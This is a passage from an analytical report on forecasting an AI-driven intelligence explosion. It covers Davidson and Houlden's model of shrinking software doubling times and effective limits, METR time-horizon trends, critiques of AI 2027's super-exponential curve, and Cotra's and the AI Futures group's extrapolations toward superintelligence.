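1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
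2. AI takes over more of the work and rounds get shorter. The growth rate climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Rounds reach their minimum length. Capability grows exponentially again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

A graph of this would show the doubling time holding steady, falling, holding steady again at a much lower level, and finally rising.

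A numerical example shows how the second phase gives way to the third. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes 100 days, and each later round is 10 percent shorter than the last. If this pattern continued forever, there would be a singularity on day 1,000. Now suppose that no round can take less than five days. The first 29 rounds are unchanged and finish on about day 953. Every later round takes five days, so by day 1,000 capability has doubled 38 times instead of infinitely many times.

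A singular curve fitted to the first 29 rounds would match perfectly for more than two and a half years, then fail less than seven weeks before the date it predicted for the singularity. The minimum may not take effect so abruptly, though. Ord expects the growth rate to rise more and more slowly towards the end of the second phase, and a careful observer might notice this before the curve failed completely.

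Growth would still be extremely fast after the acceleration ended. At one doubling every five days, capability would double another 73 times in the following year if it didn't reach a ceiling. Progress could become hard to manage even without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human rate.

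## How far software can improve before doublings slow down

Even if companies kept shortening each round of improvement, software could not keep doubling forever on the same chips. No program will ever make a pocket calculator think like a top human expert. In Forethought's model, Davidson and Houlden use the term "effective limits" for the point beyond which software can't get more out of given hardware. The distance to those limits determines how many doublings a takeoff can contain and how soon they start to slow down.

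Davidson and Houlden estimate that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) from its limits when AI research becomes fully automated. Effective compute for AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat that distance as 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. They reach the estimate by comparing AI training with human learning, and then human learning with the best learning they think possible.

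### From automated researchers to human learning

If the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a person uses about 10<sup>24</sup> operations to grow up and become an expert over 30 years, or about a billion seconds. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first system able to automate AI research will take 10<sup>28</sup> operations to train, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest AI company could manage by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times as much computation as a person uses, or 4 orders of magnitude more. Both figures are very uncertain, so Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

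They also assume that the trained system gets as much research out of each operation as an expert's brain does. This fits their definition of full automation. A company that can run 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second could run the equivalent of a million brains. If it had 1,000 human researchers, it could run about 1,000 brain equivalents per researcher, close to the 900-fold increase in labour that the definition requires.

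The gap to human learning depends on the training budget. If a system trained on 10<sup>27</sup> operations achieved full automation, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 4, and software would have less room to improve.

### From human learning to the limits

Human learning is not the best possible either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways AI might learn more from the same amount of computation.

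| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Why human learning falls short |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | A lifetime is short for a brain with so many connections |
| More time on relevant data | at least 3 to 10 times | People can focus on learning for perhaps 8 hours a day |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Nobody can show people examples of superhuman work |
| Fewer physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Signals in the brain are slow, and each connection adjusts using only nearby information |
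| Combining the best human traits | 3 to 10 times | Abilities vary widely between people |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times | Evolution searches blindly, and the genome holds only about a billion bits |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | People have to communicate through language |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 seemed extremely high and suspected some of the gains overlapped, so they lowered the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

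The first row contributes most of the uncertainty. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 words or word pieces of data for each adjustable number in the model. The brain has perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> connections but takes in only about 10<sup>9</sup> pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one a second, which is one piece for every 100,000 connections. If the same rule applied to brains, a much smaller brain that learned for much longer could do as well with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less computation. Animals can't study for thousands of years, so evolution may not have had this option. But the brain works differently from a language model and may follow a different rule, which is why the row starts at only 10.

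Most of the other figures are guesses. Davidson says he asked people with relevant expertise how large each gain might be, then had others review the answers. Lowering the top of the range also lowered the central estimate. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of all the rows gives a gain of about 9 orders of magnitude, but the middle of the range from 4 to 10 is 7.

Past progress offers only a weak check on these numbers. Davidson and Houlden note that Epoch AI found a hundredfold fall over three years in the compute needed to match GPT-2, and no examples of much larger gains. Even the 700-fold fall that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026 is slightly less than 3 orders of magnitude. But these figures measure how little compute a company needs to reproduce an old level of ability, while the estimate of 6 to 16 concerns how much ability it can get from a fixed amount of training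 compute. The room to reduce training compute is probably smaller, because nobody could train a human-level system with the compute that GPT-4 used to produce one word. When the researcher Lukas Finnveden raised this difference, Davidson agreed that it weakened the historical argument against a high limit.

Finnveden also pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about 8 orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson replied that transistors started out far worse than anything evolution had produced. He estimated that the brain is only about 6 orders of magnitude less energy-efficient than allowed by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. These examples show that technologies sometimes improve by such large factors, but they provide little evidence of how far learning can improve.

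### How the model slows the doublings

The returns to software research, *r*, fall steadily in the model as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden simulate a takeoff one doubling at a time:

1. Start with the first doubling time, the initial returns *r*<sub>0</sub>, and the number of doublings to the ceiling, *N*.
2. Double the software and move the clock forward by the present doubling time.
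3. Multiply the doubling time by 2<sup>*p*(1/*r* − 1)</sup> to get the next one, where *p* is the parallel-labour exponent.
4. Subtract *r*<sub>0</sub>/*N* from *r*, and go back to step 2.

After *N* doublings, *r* is zero and the next doubling would take infinitely long.

To find *N*, they convert years of AI progress into software doublings, assuming that effective compute has been doubling four times a year. Since they count each doubling of training efficiency as two software doublings, software has to double eight times to produce a year of AI progress by itself. The median distance of 11 years is therefore 88 doublings. Converting 11 factors of ten exactly would give 73. A footnote in the paper mentions only the four doublings a year, which would make *N* 44. But then even the most distant limit would allow only eight years of progress, and many of the published simulations reach ten.

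With the median values, *r* starts at 1.2 and falls by about 0.014 with each doubling. The first doubling takes 11.4 days, the second 11.0 and the third 10.7. The next table shows this case and one in which *r* starts at 2.4. Both cases start at 8 times the baseline pace, with *p* at 0.3 and *N* at 88.

| Doublings completed | *r*, starting at 1.2 | Next doubling takes | *r*, starting at 2.4 | Next doubling takes |
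|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 2.40 | 11 days |
| 15 | 1.00 | 9 days | 1.99 | 2 days |
| 30 | 0.79 | 12 days | 1.58 | 13 hours |
| 45 | 0.59 | 50 days | 1.17 | 5 hours |
| 60 | 0.38 | nearly 4 years | 0.76 | 6 hours |
| 75 | 0.18 | 15,000 years | 0.35 | 3 days |

Doubling times shrink until *r* falls to 1 and lengthen after that. When *r* starts at 1.2, after about 28 doublings progress is slower than it was at the start, and it practically stops with a third of the distance to the ceiling still to go. The ceiling therefore slows progress long before software gets near it. When *r* starts at 2.4, software covers most of the distance within a few months.

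### How fast progress gets at its peak

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* treats the initial speed-up, the acceleration, the peak rate of progress and the height of the final plateau as separate questions. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a short calculation connects the first three.

Once software has covered a fraction *x* of the doublings to its ceiling, the returns are *r*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *x*). They reach 1 when

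*x* = 1 − 1/*r*<sub>0</sub>.

Doubling times therefore shrink over the first sixth of the distance if *r* starts at 1.2, and over the first 58 percent if *r* starts at 2.4. If *r* starts at 1 or below, they never shrink.

With each software doubling, the pace of progress doubles *p*(1 − 1/*r*) times. Adding this up from the start to the peak gives the total number of times the pace doubles:

*pN* ∫ (1 − 1/(*r*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *x*))) d*x* = *pN*(1 − (1 + ln *r*<sub>0</sub>)/*r*<sub>0</sub>),

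where the integral runs from 0 to 1 − 1/*r*<sub>0</sub> and ln is the natural logarithm. With *p* at 0.3 and *N* at 88, *pN* is 26.4. If *r* starts at 1.2, the bracket is only 0.015, so the pace doubles 0.39 times and peaks at about 1.3 times its starting value. If *r* starts at 2.4, the bracket is 0.22, and the pace doubles 5.8 times.

| Initial returns | Distance covered before the peak | Rise in pace | Shortest doubling time |
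|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | none | none | 11 days |
| 1.2 | 17% | 1.3 times | 9 days |
| 1.7 | 41% | 6 times | 2 days |
| 2.4 | 58% | 55 times | 5 hours |
| 3.6 | 72% | about 800 times | 20 minutes |

The rise is so steep because higher returns make progress accelerate for longer and by more with each doubling. Halving either *p* or *N* halves the number of times the pace doubles, which would reduce a 55-fold rise to about sevenfold.

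The initial speed-up scales the pace throughout the takeoff, so starting twice as fast doubles the peak pace and halves the time taken to reach it. Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up, 2 to 32, therefore changes the peak pace by a factor of 16. For acceleration to raise the pace 16-fold, initial returns (*r*) must be about 2, and they give only about a 27 percent probability that *r* is above 2. When *r* is below the median of 1.2, the starting pace determines the peak almost entirely, but near the top of the range for *r*, acceleration matters far more.

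The fastest peaks are probably impossible, because a doubling every five hours leaves very little time to train and test anything, and one every 20 minutes leaves almost none. If each round of improvement has a minimum length, as Ord expects, doublings would not become as fast as these peaks, though software could still double many times at the fastest pace the minimum allows.

### How much progress fits into a year

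A very fast peak may last only days, so progress over a whole year is a more useful measure. The following table shows the progress made in the fastest 12 months of a takeoff, measured in years of overall AI progress at the 2020 to 2024 pace. As before, *p* is 0.3 and *N* is 88.

| Initial returns | Initial speed-up of 2 | Speed-up of 8 | Speed-up of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 years | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
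| 1.2 | 1.3 years | 4.4 years | 6.7 years |
| 2.4 | 9 years | 10 years | 10.5 years |

When returns are 1.2 or lower, a faster start makes a large difference. Raising the speed-up from 2 to 32 multiplies progress by about three and a half in the first row and five in the second. In the last row it adds very little, because software makes nearly all of the 11 years of available progress within 12 months, whatever its starting pace.

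A slow start still delays progress. With returns of 2.4 and a speed-up of 2, AI makes only slightly more than two years of progress in its first 12 months. Most of the gains come in the next five months. This takeoff makes less progress in its first year than one with returns of 1.2 and a speed-up of 8, but soon makes much more.

### What the simulations found

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing each input at random from its range. They treated every distance to the limits from 6 to 16 years as equally likely. For each run, they recorded how much overall AI progress happened within one year and within four months.

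They also ran the two variants described earlier, one with retraining and one with a gradual start. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a separate calculation. It uses the same range of initial speed-ups but assumes the pace then stays constant, with no ceiling.

| Progress and period | Main model | With retraining | Gradual start | Constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
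| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 41% | 48% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 14% | 24% | 0% |

A model with a constant pace of software progress and no feedback gives almost the same one-year figures as the main model. If half of past progress came from software, software must improve 6 times as fast as before to fit three years of overall progress into one, and about 60 percent of the range for the initial speed-up lies above 6. To fit ten years into one, software must improve 20 times as fast, and 17 percent of the range lies above 20. The main model's one-year results therefore don't show that feedback matters.

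The four-month results do depend on feedback. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before. No initial speed-up in the range is that high, so every run that reaches that rate has to accelerate first.

The one-year figures are also similar partly by coincidence, because the two models reach ten years of progress in different ways. With a constant pace, only the fastest starts produce that much progress in a year. In Finnveden's experiments with the published model, changing the initial speed-up moved the chance of ten years of progress in one year by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Removing the ceiling raised that chance to about 60 percent, and so did setting *r* to 3.6. High returns alone would often not be enough to produce ten years of progress in one year, and neither would distant limits alone.

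Retraining makes no clear difference. When Davidson and Houlden reran the main model alongside the variants, its one-year figures were 56 and 17 percent, so differences of one or two percentage points may be due to chance.

The gradual-start version of the model nearly doubles the chance of ten years of progress in one year. Most of the increase comes from its higher inputs, which include median returns of 1.7 and a median distance of 14 years. By the formula above, these medians imply that the pace rises about tenfold before it peaks, compared with 1.3 times in the main model. Davidson has said that a gradual start would produce a slower takeoff if the inputs were unchanged.

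Davidson and Houlden's main results are about 60 and 20 percent, though they say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted". For scale, they note that three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT, and another three separated that from o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. They also use Greenblatt's guess that six years of progress, a millionfold rise in effective compute, would take a company from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million, each thinking 120 times as fast. The new systems would also surpass the best human researcher by about three times the gap between a top expert and a typical one.

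Growth in compute would add to these totals. At its recent rate, this growth contributes about half a year of progress each year. Davidson thinks it might add a full year in practice, because more compute also speeds up software research.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI won't make 30 years of progress in one year without a major change in how AI works. This follows from their inputs, because no run can go past its limits, which are at most 16 years of progress away. They acknowledge that their model leaves out radical new approaches and the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation, and that it therefore underestimates the chance of both very large and very small takeoffs.

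### Is the range for the limits too narrow?

One early reader asked why better learning algorithms should give a 3 to 30 times gain rather than 300 or 3 million times. The known laws of physics hardly restrict the answer. The reader also worried that a forecast with equations and simulations would make people overestimate the evidence behind it.

Davidson defended the model by saying it was only four lines of code, so other people could see and change its assumptions. But he agreed that this row of the estimate was especially poorly grounded, and that the real uncertainty about the limits was much wider than the range in the simulations. He then added warnings about guesswork to the paper. He still thought the estimate was somewhat informative, since the gap between AI and human learning could have turned out much larger or smaller, and ten orders of magnitude is more than AI software has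 ever gained.

Finnveden made the same complaint about the upper end. He noticed that the paper's high figures multiplied to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 it gave at the time, and he didn't find 14 implausible for arbitrarily advanced technology. Davidson corrected the arithmetic and reran the model, raising the maximum gap between human learning and the limits from 10 orders of magnitude to 16. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed, but the chance of ten years rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of 15 years of progress in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent.

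The three-year forecast is fairly safe from errors about the limits, because it requires only 24 doublings and even the lowest limit in the range allows 48. The ten-year forecast is not, because it requires 80 doublings and 40 percent of the range is below that.

### Is the decline in returns realistic?

No measurements support the assumption that *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling. Davidson and Houlden say it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might fall much sooner, for example if large improvements need enormous experiments that a company with fixed compute can't run. Or they might stay near their present level until software is within a factor of ten of its limits.

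The peak pace of progress depends heavily on how *r* declines. If *r* stayed at 1.2 up to a ceiling 88 doublings away, the pace would rise 21-fold instead of 1.3-fold. If it stayed at 2.4, the pace would rise more than 40,000-fold instead of 55-fold, though no real company could achieve the larger increase. If returns instead fell to zero within 44 doublings, the pace would rise about 1.1-fold from a starting *r* of 1.2 and 7-fold from 2.4. Finnveden found that keeping *r* constant up to the ceiling raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from slightly under 20 percent to 33 percent.

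Davidson suspects that his assumption makes takeoffs too large. If *r* starts at 4 and the limits are 15 orders of magnitude away, progress in the model keeps accelerating for three quarters of that distance, or about 11 orders of magnitude. He thinks *r* could well fall below 1 after only a few orders of magnitude, because high returns at the beginning are weak evidence about returns far beyond anything observed. For very long takeoffs, this earlier slowdown seems the better guess, because past estimates of *r* cover gains of a few orders of magnitude at most.

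### Could a takeoff end after one order of magnitude?

Davidson and Houlden expect a software intelligence explosion to last for several orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress. They report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in a 2025 essay, doubted it would last for more than one. Erdil co-wrote the study behind the estimates for chess and computer vision.

Davidson and Houlden disagree less with Erdil and Barnett if the question is only how long progress keeps accelerating. In Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling times shrink for about 15 doublings, slightly less than two orders of magnitude. But progress remains faster than it was from 2020 to 2024 for about 49 doublings, or six orders of magnitude. If Erdil and Barnett are also right about the total gain, a takeoff would bring only about one year's worth of AI progress before the company had to wait for more chips or new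 data.

A shortage of compute could produce something close to their forecast. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.83, doubling times stopped shrinking within ten doublings, or slightly more than one order of magnitude, even when *r* started at 2.4. Davidson and Houlden's model can't produce this result.

Training data could also run short. Davidson and Houlden count data as part of software, so their baseline includes gains that AI companies made by training on more of the internet. There is no second internet to train on, so AI researchers would have to get new data by doing difficult tasks, building practice environments or finding unused sources, which could take a lot of compute. Davidson calls the lack of careful thought about data one of the biggest weaknesses of the model and of most work on intelligence explosions. He adds that internet text is poorly suited to teaching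 many real tasks, so AI systems with plenty of time might write much better training material.

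## Forecasts built on shrinking doubling times

Forethought's model calculates doubling times from assumptions about research. Other forecasters fit a curve to measurements of today's AI systems and extend it. If they assume that doubling times shrink, they also have to decide how quickly, and that decision can affect the forecast date more than the measurements do.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters often extrapolate the trend in METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in 50 percent of attempts. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Requiring a higher success rate gives a much shorter horizon. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent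 success and 25 minutes at 80 percent.

The first version of the measurement, in March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. METR revised its task set in January 2026, and *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the new figures, then put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

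The doubling time halved once and then stayed about the same. The January essay had predicted that it would lengthen again in 2026 or 2027, because much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning and companies could not keep multiplying the compute they used for it. By November, the doubling time had neither lengthened nor halved again. Each figure averages over many models, so a very recent change might not show up yet.

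The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect how fast they grow, but an error that grows with task length would. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours in its January set and estimated the times for the rest.

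Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a constant rate, their horizons would grow quickly between 2 and 30 minutes, and progress would then seem to slow down. The flat range can't explain the recent 3.6-month figure, because the leading models had already passed 30 minutes by early 2025.

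### Why the horizon is not cognitive output

The time horizon measures the length of the tasks that AI can do, while cognitive output measures how much useful research AI systems do on a fixed stock of compute, so one can double without the other. A model could learn to do tasks twice as long while needing four times the compute for each. A company could also halve the compute needed to run a model, which would double cognitive output without changing the time horizon.

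Ord points out that an AI system's time horizon can become infinite while its other abilities lag behind. A system that succeeded at least half the time on software tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, even if it were expensive to run or bad at choosing what to work on. A singularity in the horizon therefore doesn't imply one in cognitive output.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes newer METR tests that show some of these gaps on tasks requiring more judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

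*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks their own staff give to AI. At 80 percent success, extrapolations of METR's time horizon were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. A constant ratio would leave the doubling time unchanged, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

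*TasteVal*, the test of how well AI systems choose experiments, measures something closer to research output. In each of its eight open-ended AI research tasks, the model under test designs experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws conclusions. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. The three-month doubling time of this efficiency matches the usual baseline for software doublings but doesn't confirm it, because choosing experiments well is only one part of research.

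### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

The *AI 2027* team published a timelines forecast with its scenario in 2025. One of its methods extrapolated the growth of METR's horizon to the point where AI could do the work of a superhuman coder. The team gave weight to both exponential growth and a super-exponential curve in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

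The second curve has a doubling-time ratio of 0.9, so its doubling times add up to ten times the first one. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, however short it was at the start. The blogger titotal's 2025 post *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* centred on this, arguing that the result depended more on the assumption of shrinking doubling times than on the horizon AI had actually reached.

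The table shows how strong the effect is. It gives the number of months needed to reach a horizon of 2,000 hours (about one working year) from different starting horizons, assuming the first doubling takes four months.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each 5% shorter | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 23 | 92 | 55 | 36 |
| 15 minutes | 13 | 52 | 39 | 30 |
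| 1 hour | 11 | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| 4 hours | 9 | 36 | 30 | 25 |
| Infinite horizon reached | all | never | 80 | 40 |

With a constant doubling time, starting from a time horizon of one second instead of one hour delays the target by four years. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the same 3,600-fold difference delays it by only nine months. An AI system limited to one-second tasks would then be about three years from doing a year's work by itself. This is a good reason to distrust the curve for long extrapolations, since the forecast barely depends on the current time horizon, which is the main thing METR measures.

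The critique is right that the starting horizon matters little on this curve, but the first doubling time matters much more. Every number of months in the table is proportional to the first doubling time, so a first doubling of two months instead of four would halve them all. With a starting horizon of one hour, that takes 14 months off the figure in the last column, while quadrupling the starting horizon takes off less than three.

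The forecasters defended the curve by arguing that the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point. An AI system that did at least as well as people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. If such a system is possible, this is a sound argument for some acceleration, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins or that each doubling should be 10 percent shorter than the last. Those two assumptions determine the date.

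In a discussion of GPT-5's results in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that the super-exponential line on the *AI 2027* graph reached a horizon of four hours at 80 percent success by the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes in August, so the horizon would have had to double more than three times in under five months to match the line. The commenter called this strong evidence against the super-exponential model. It was strong evidence against that line, but a super-exponential curve that started lower or accelerated more gently could still have fitted.

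### The AI Futures Model

The same group later built the AI Futures Model, which simulates how automating research changes the pace of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the group's latest forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic. They estimate from that assessment that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This is roughly METR's figure of 1.9 with only 80 percent of the increase credited to AI.

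The figure was a surprise because, less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive assumptions, Kokotajlo's, implied less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026. The group says the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2025, progress on METR's horizon had been behind the scenario.

Lifland and colleagues use several methods to forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

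| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Straight-line extension of AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extension of Anthropic's reported levels of automation | late 2027 |
| Extension of the research speed-up gained per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Exponential extension of staff reports of their own productivity | mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

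The straight-line method assumes that the recent pace continues without further acceleration from automation, yet its date is only five to seven months later than the full model's. Part of that gap arises because the full model usually starts AI with better research judgement, rather than because of acceleration. For a milestone this close, the forecast depends more on the current pace than on whether later doublings get shorter.

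Lifland and colleagues got the February date by running the model with many different assumptions and keeping only the runs in which AI's speed-up reaches 1.7 in November 2026. Those runs were unlikely under the original assumptions, so the forecast relies on the model's extremes, where its designers had the least reason to think it accurate. If the real speed-up came from something the model leaves out, this filtering would still attribute it to one of the model's parameters. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

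The model predicts slower progress when its runs must also match a measured speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because in most of the runs that matched November alone, AI's contribution grew faster than that. The speed-up at one date gives little indication of how fast it is growing, and that growth largely determines what happens next.

All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They did not simply adopt the February median. Before the update, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, gave such a researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

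### Cotra's one-year extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, whose estimate of the gain in labour at Anthropic appeared earlier, used the same assessment for a much simpler forecast. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes the central passage. It rests on three assumptions:

- AI is now making progress almost twice as fast.
- About a year of progress took AI from a modest contribution to this level.
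- The acceleration is smooth, so an equal amount of progress will double the pace again.

At twice the pace, the same amount of progress takes half as long, so the next doubling of the pace takes six months, the one after that three months, and the next six weeks. If the halving continues without end, these times add up to one year, when capabilities would in theory be infinite. Cotra calls the calculation naive and expects software to reach a ceiling first, but only far above today's level. The conclusion is that AI would reach "extreme superintelligence within a year" if the assumptions held.

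This is Solomonoff's series with the pace of progress in place of computing speed. METR's data provide only the first interval, about 12 months. The ratio of one half comes from assuming that every doubling of the pace needs the same amount of progress. Under that assumption, the time left always equals the length of the most recent doubling of the pace.

The same curve can be fitted to any measured speed-up. The pace is inversely proportional to the time left, so if it rises by a factor *s* over 12 months,

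time left = 12 months/(*s* − 1).

| Rise in pace over 12 months | Time left |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 40 months |
| 1.4 times | 30 months |
| 1.7 times | 17 months |
| 2 times | 12 months |
| 3 times | 6 months |

METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, so its uncertainty alone spreads the date from six months to more than three years. The 1.4 in the table is METR's estimate for all developers, and the 1.7 is the AI-driven speed-up that Lifland and colleagues use.

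The later steps are also the least plausible. After nine months, progress would be eight times as fast as before, and the next doubling would take six weeks, half as long as a typical training run for a leading model in 2025.

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, accepts the basic reasoning but gives it less than full weight. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, in a statement that Häggström also quotes. He cites METR's findings as the main recent evidence and refers to Cotra's article for the modelling.

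### The extrapolation as software doubling times

Cotra's intervals are times for the pace to double, and each contains several software doublings. METR's main estimate implied that Anthropic's software doubles about every 1.1 months. If the doubling times start there and add up to 12 months, the formula *S* = *D*/(1 − *q*) gives

*q* = 1 − 1.1/12 = 0.91.

Successive doublings would take 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 months and so on, and the pace would double about every seven doublings. This assumes the pace of software progress rises in step with overall progress, which is only roughly true while compute is also growing.

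The ratio of one half is therefore less extreme than it looks. It implies that each software doubling is about 9 percent shorter than the last, compared with 3 percent in Davidson and Houlden's central case. But with the same initial doubling time of 1.1 months, their ratio of 0.966 would put the singularity about 32 months away instead of 12.

Chan and colleagues reach a similar date from very different inputs. They calculate that, after full automation, returns to research between 1.2 and 1.9 would raise the pace tenfold within about a year and a half if nothing else slowed it. With their central inputs, a 4.5-month first doubling and a ratio of 0.76, the singularity comes after about 19 months. Their first doubling takes four times as long as Cotra's, but each doubling shortens the next by much more. Agreement between two forecasts on the date is therefore weak evidence that either uses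 the right ratio.

### What the measurements show about the ratio

METR's comparison of Anthropic's progress before and after October 2025 uses one slope, and therefore one doubling time, for each period, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising during the second period. If the pace jumped in late 2025 and then stayed constant, each of the next two years would bring about two years of progress at the old rate.

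In a reader's reanalysis, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) similarly argues that the graph fits quite well with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but they don't show whether there was a jump with a moderate acceleration or a larger acceleration without a jump.

OpenAI's data show a sharper break but raise the same problem. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The models' prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is independent evidence that something changed, because it comes from another company and another kind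 of measurement. But it is again a fit with two slopes, and nobody knows how many software doublings a given fall in the error corresponds to. The error also can't fall below a minimum set by how unpredictable the text is, so its trend can't continue indefinitely.

Lifland and colleagues use two speed-ups, 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, which allow a more direct test. Three simple curves pass through both points.

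| How the pace rises | May 2027 | November 2027 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same amount every six months | 2.2 | 2.7 | no |
| By the same percentage every six months | 2.4 | 3.4 | no |
| In inverse proportion to the time left | 2.9 | 10.2 | January 2028 |

Doubling times shrink on all three curves, but they add up to a finite time only on the last. In May 2027 the curves would still differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's present estimate, so another assessment of the same quality probably couldn't distinguish them. By November 2027 the difference would be obvious, but the remaining doubling times on the last curve would add up to only about two months.

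Even a precise ratio for 2026 might not apply to a software takeoff, because AI is still taking over work from people, which shortens doubling times whether or not the returns to research are above 1. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks compute for experiments is another likely driver. To the extent that this is right, the acceleration would fade if the amount of hardware stopped growing. Tadepalli adds that automating AI research may not lead quickly to superintelligence, because progress in other fields may require data that AI companies can't easily collect.

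Tom Davidson makes a similar distinction but draws stronger conclusions from the evidence. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) calls it a strong reason to expect full automation sooner and a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. If extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, the strictest views about compute bottlenecks must be wrong, though a bottleneck could still appear later. Davidson also argues that the acceleration is evidence for a strong feedback loop even if AI labour didn't cause it, because each unit of research effort must then have produced more progress than expected, which suggests higher returns. This argument would be weaker if Tadepalli's explanation, more compute for experiments, were right, because research effort itself would then have grown faster.

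### Patel's argument from mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes a similar forecast without extending a curve. He argues from how quickly AI went from struggling with school mathematics competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems. AI did this without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research, where companies mainly want changes that improve training and can test them directly. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough to find many such changes.

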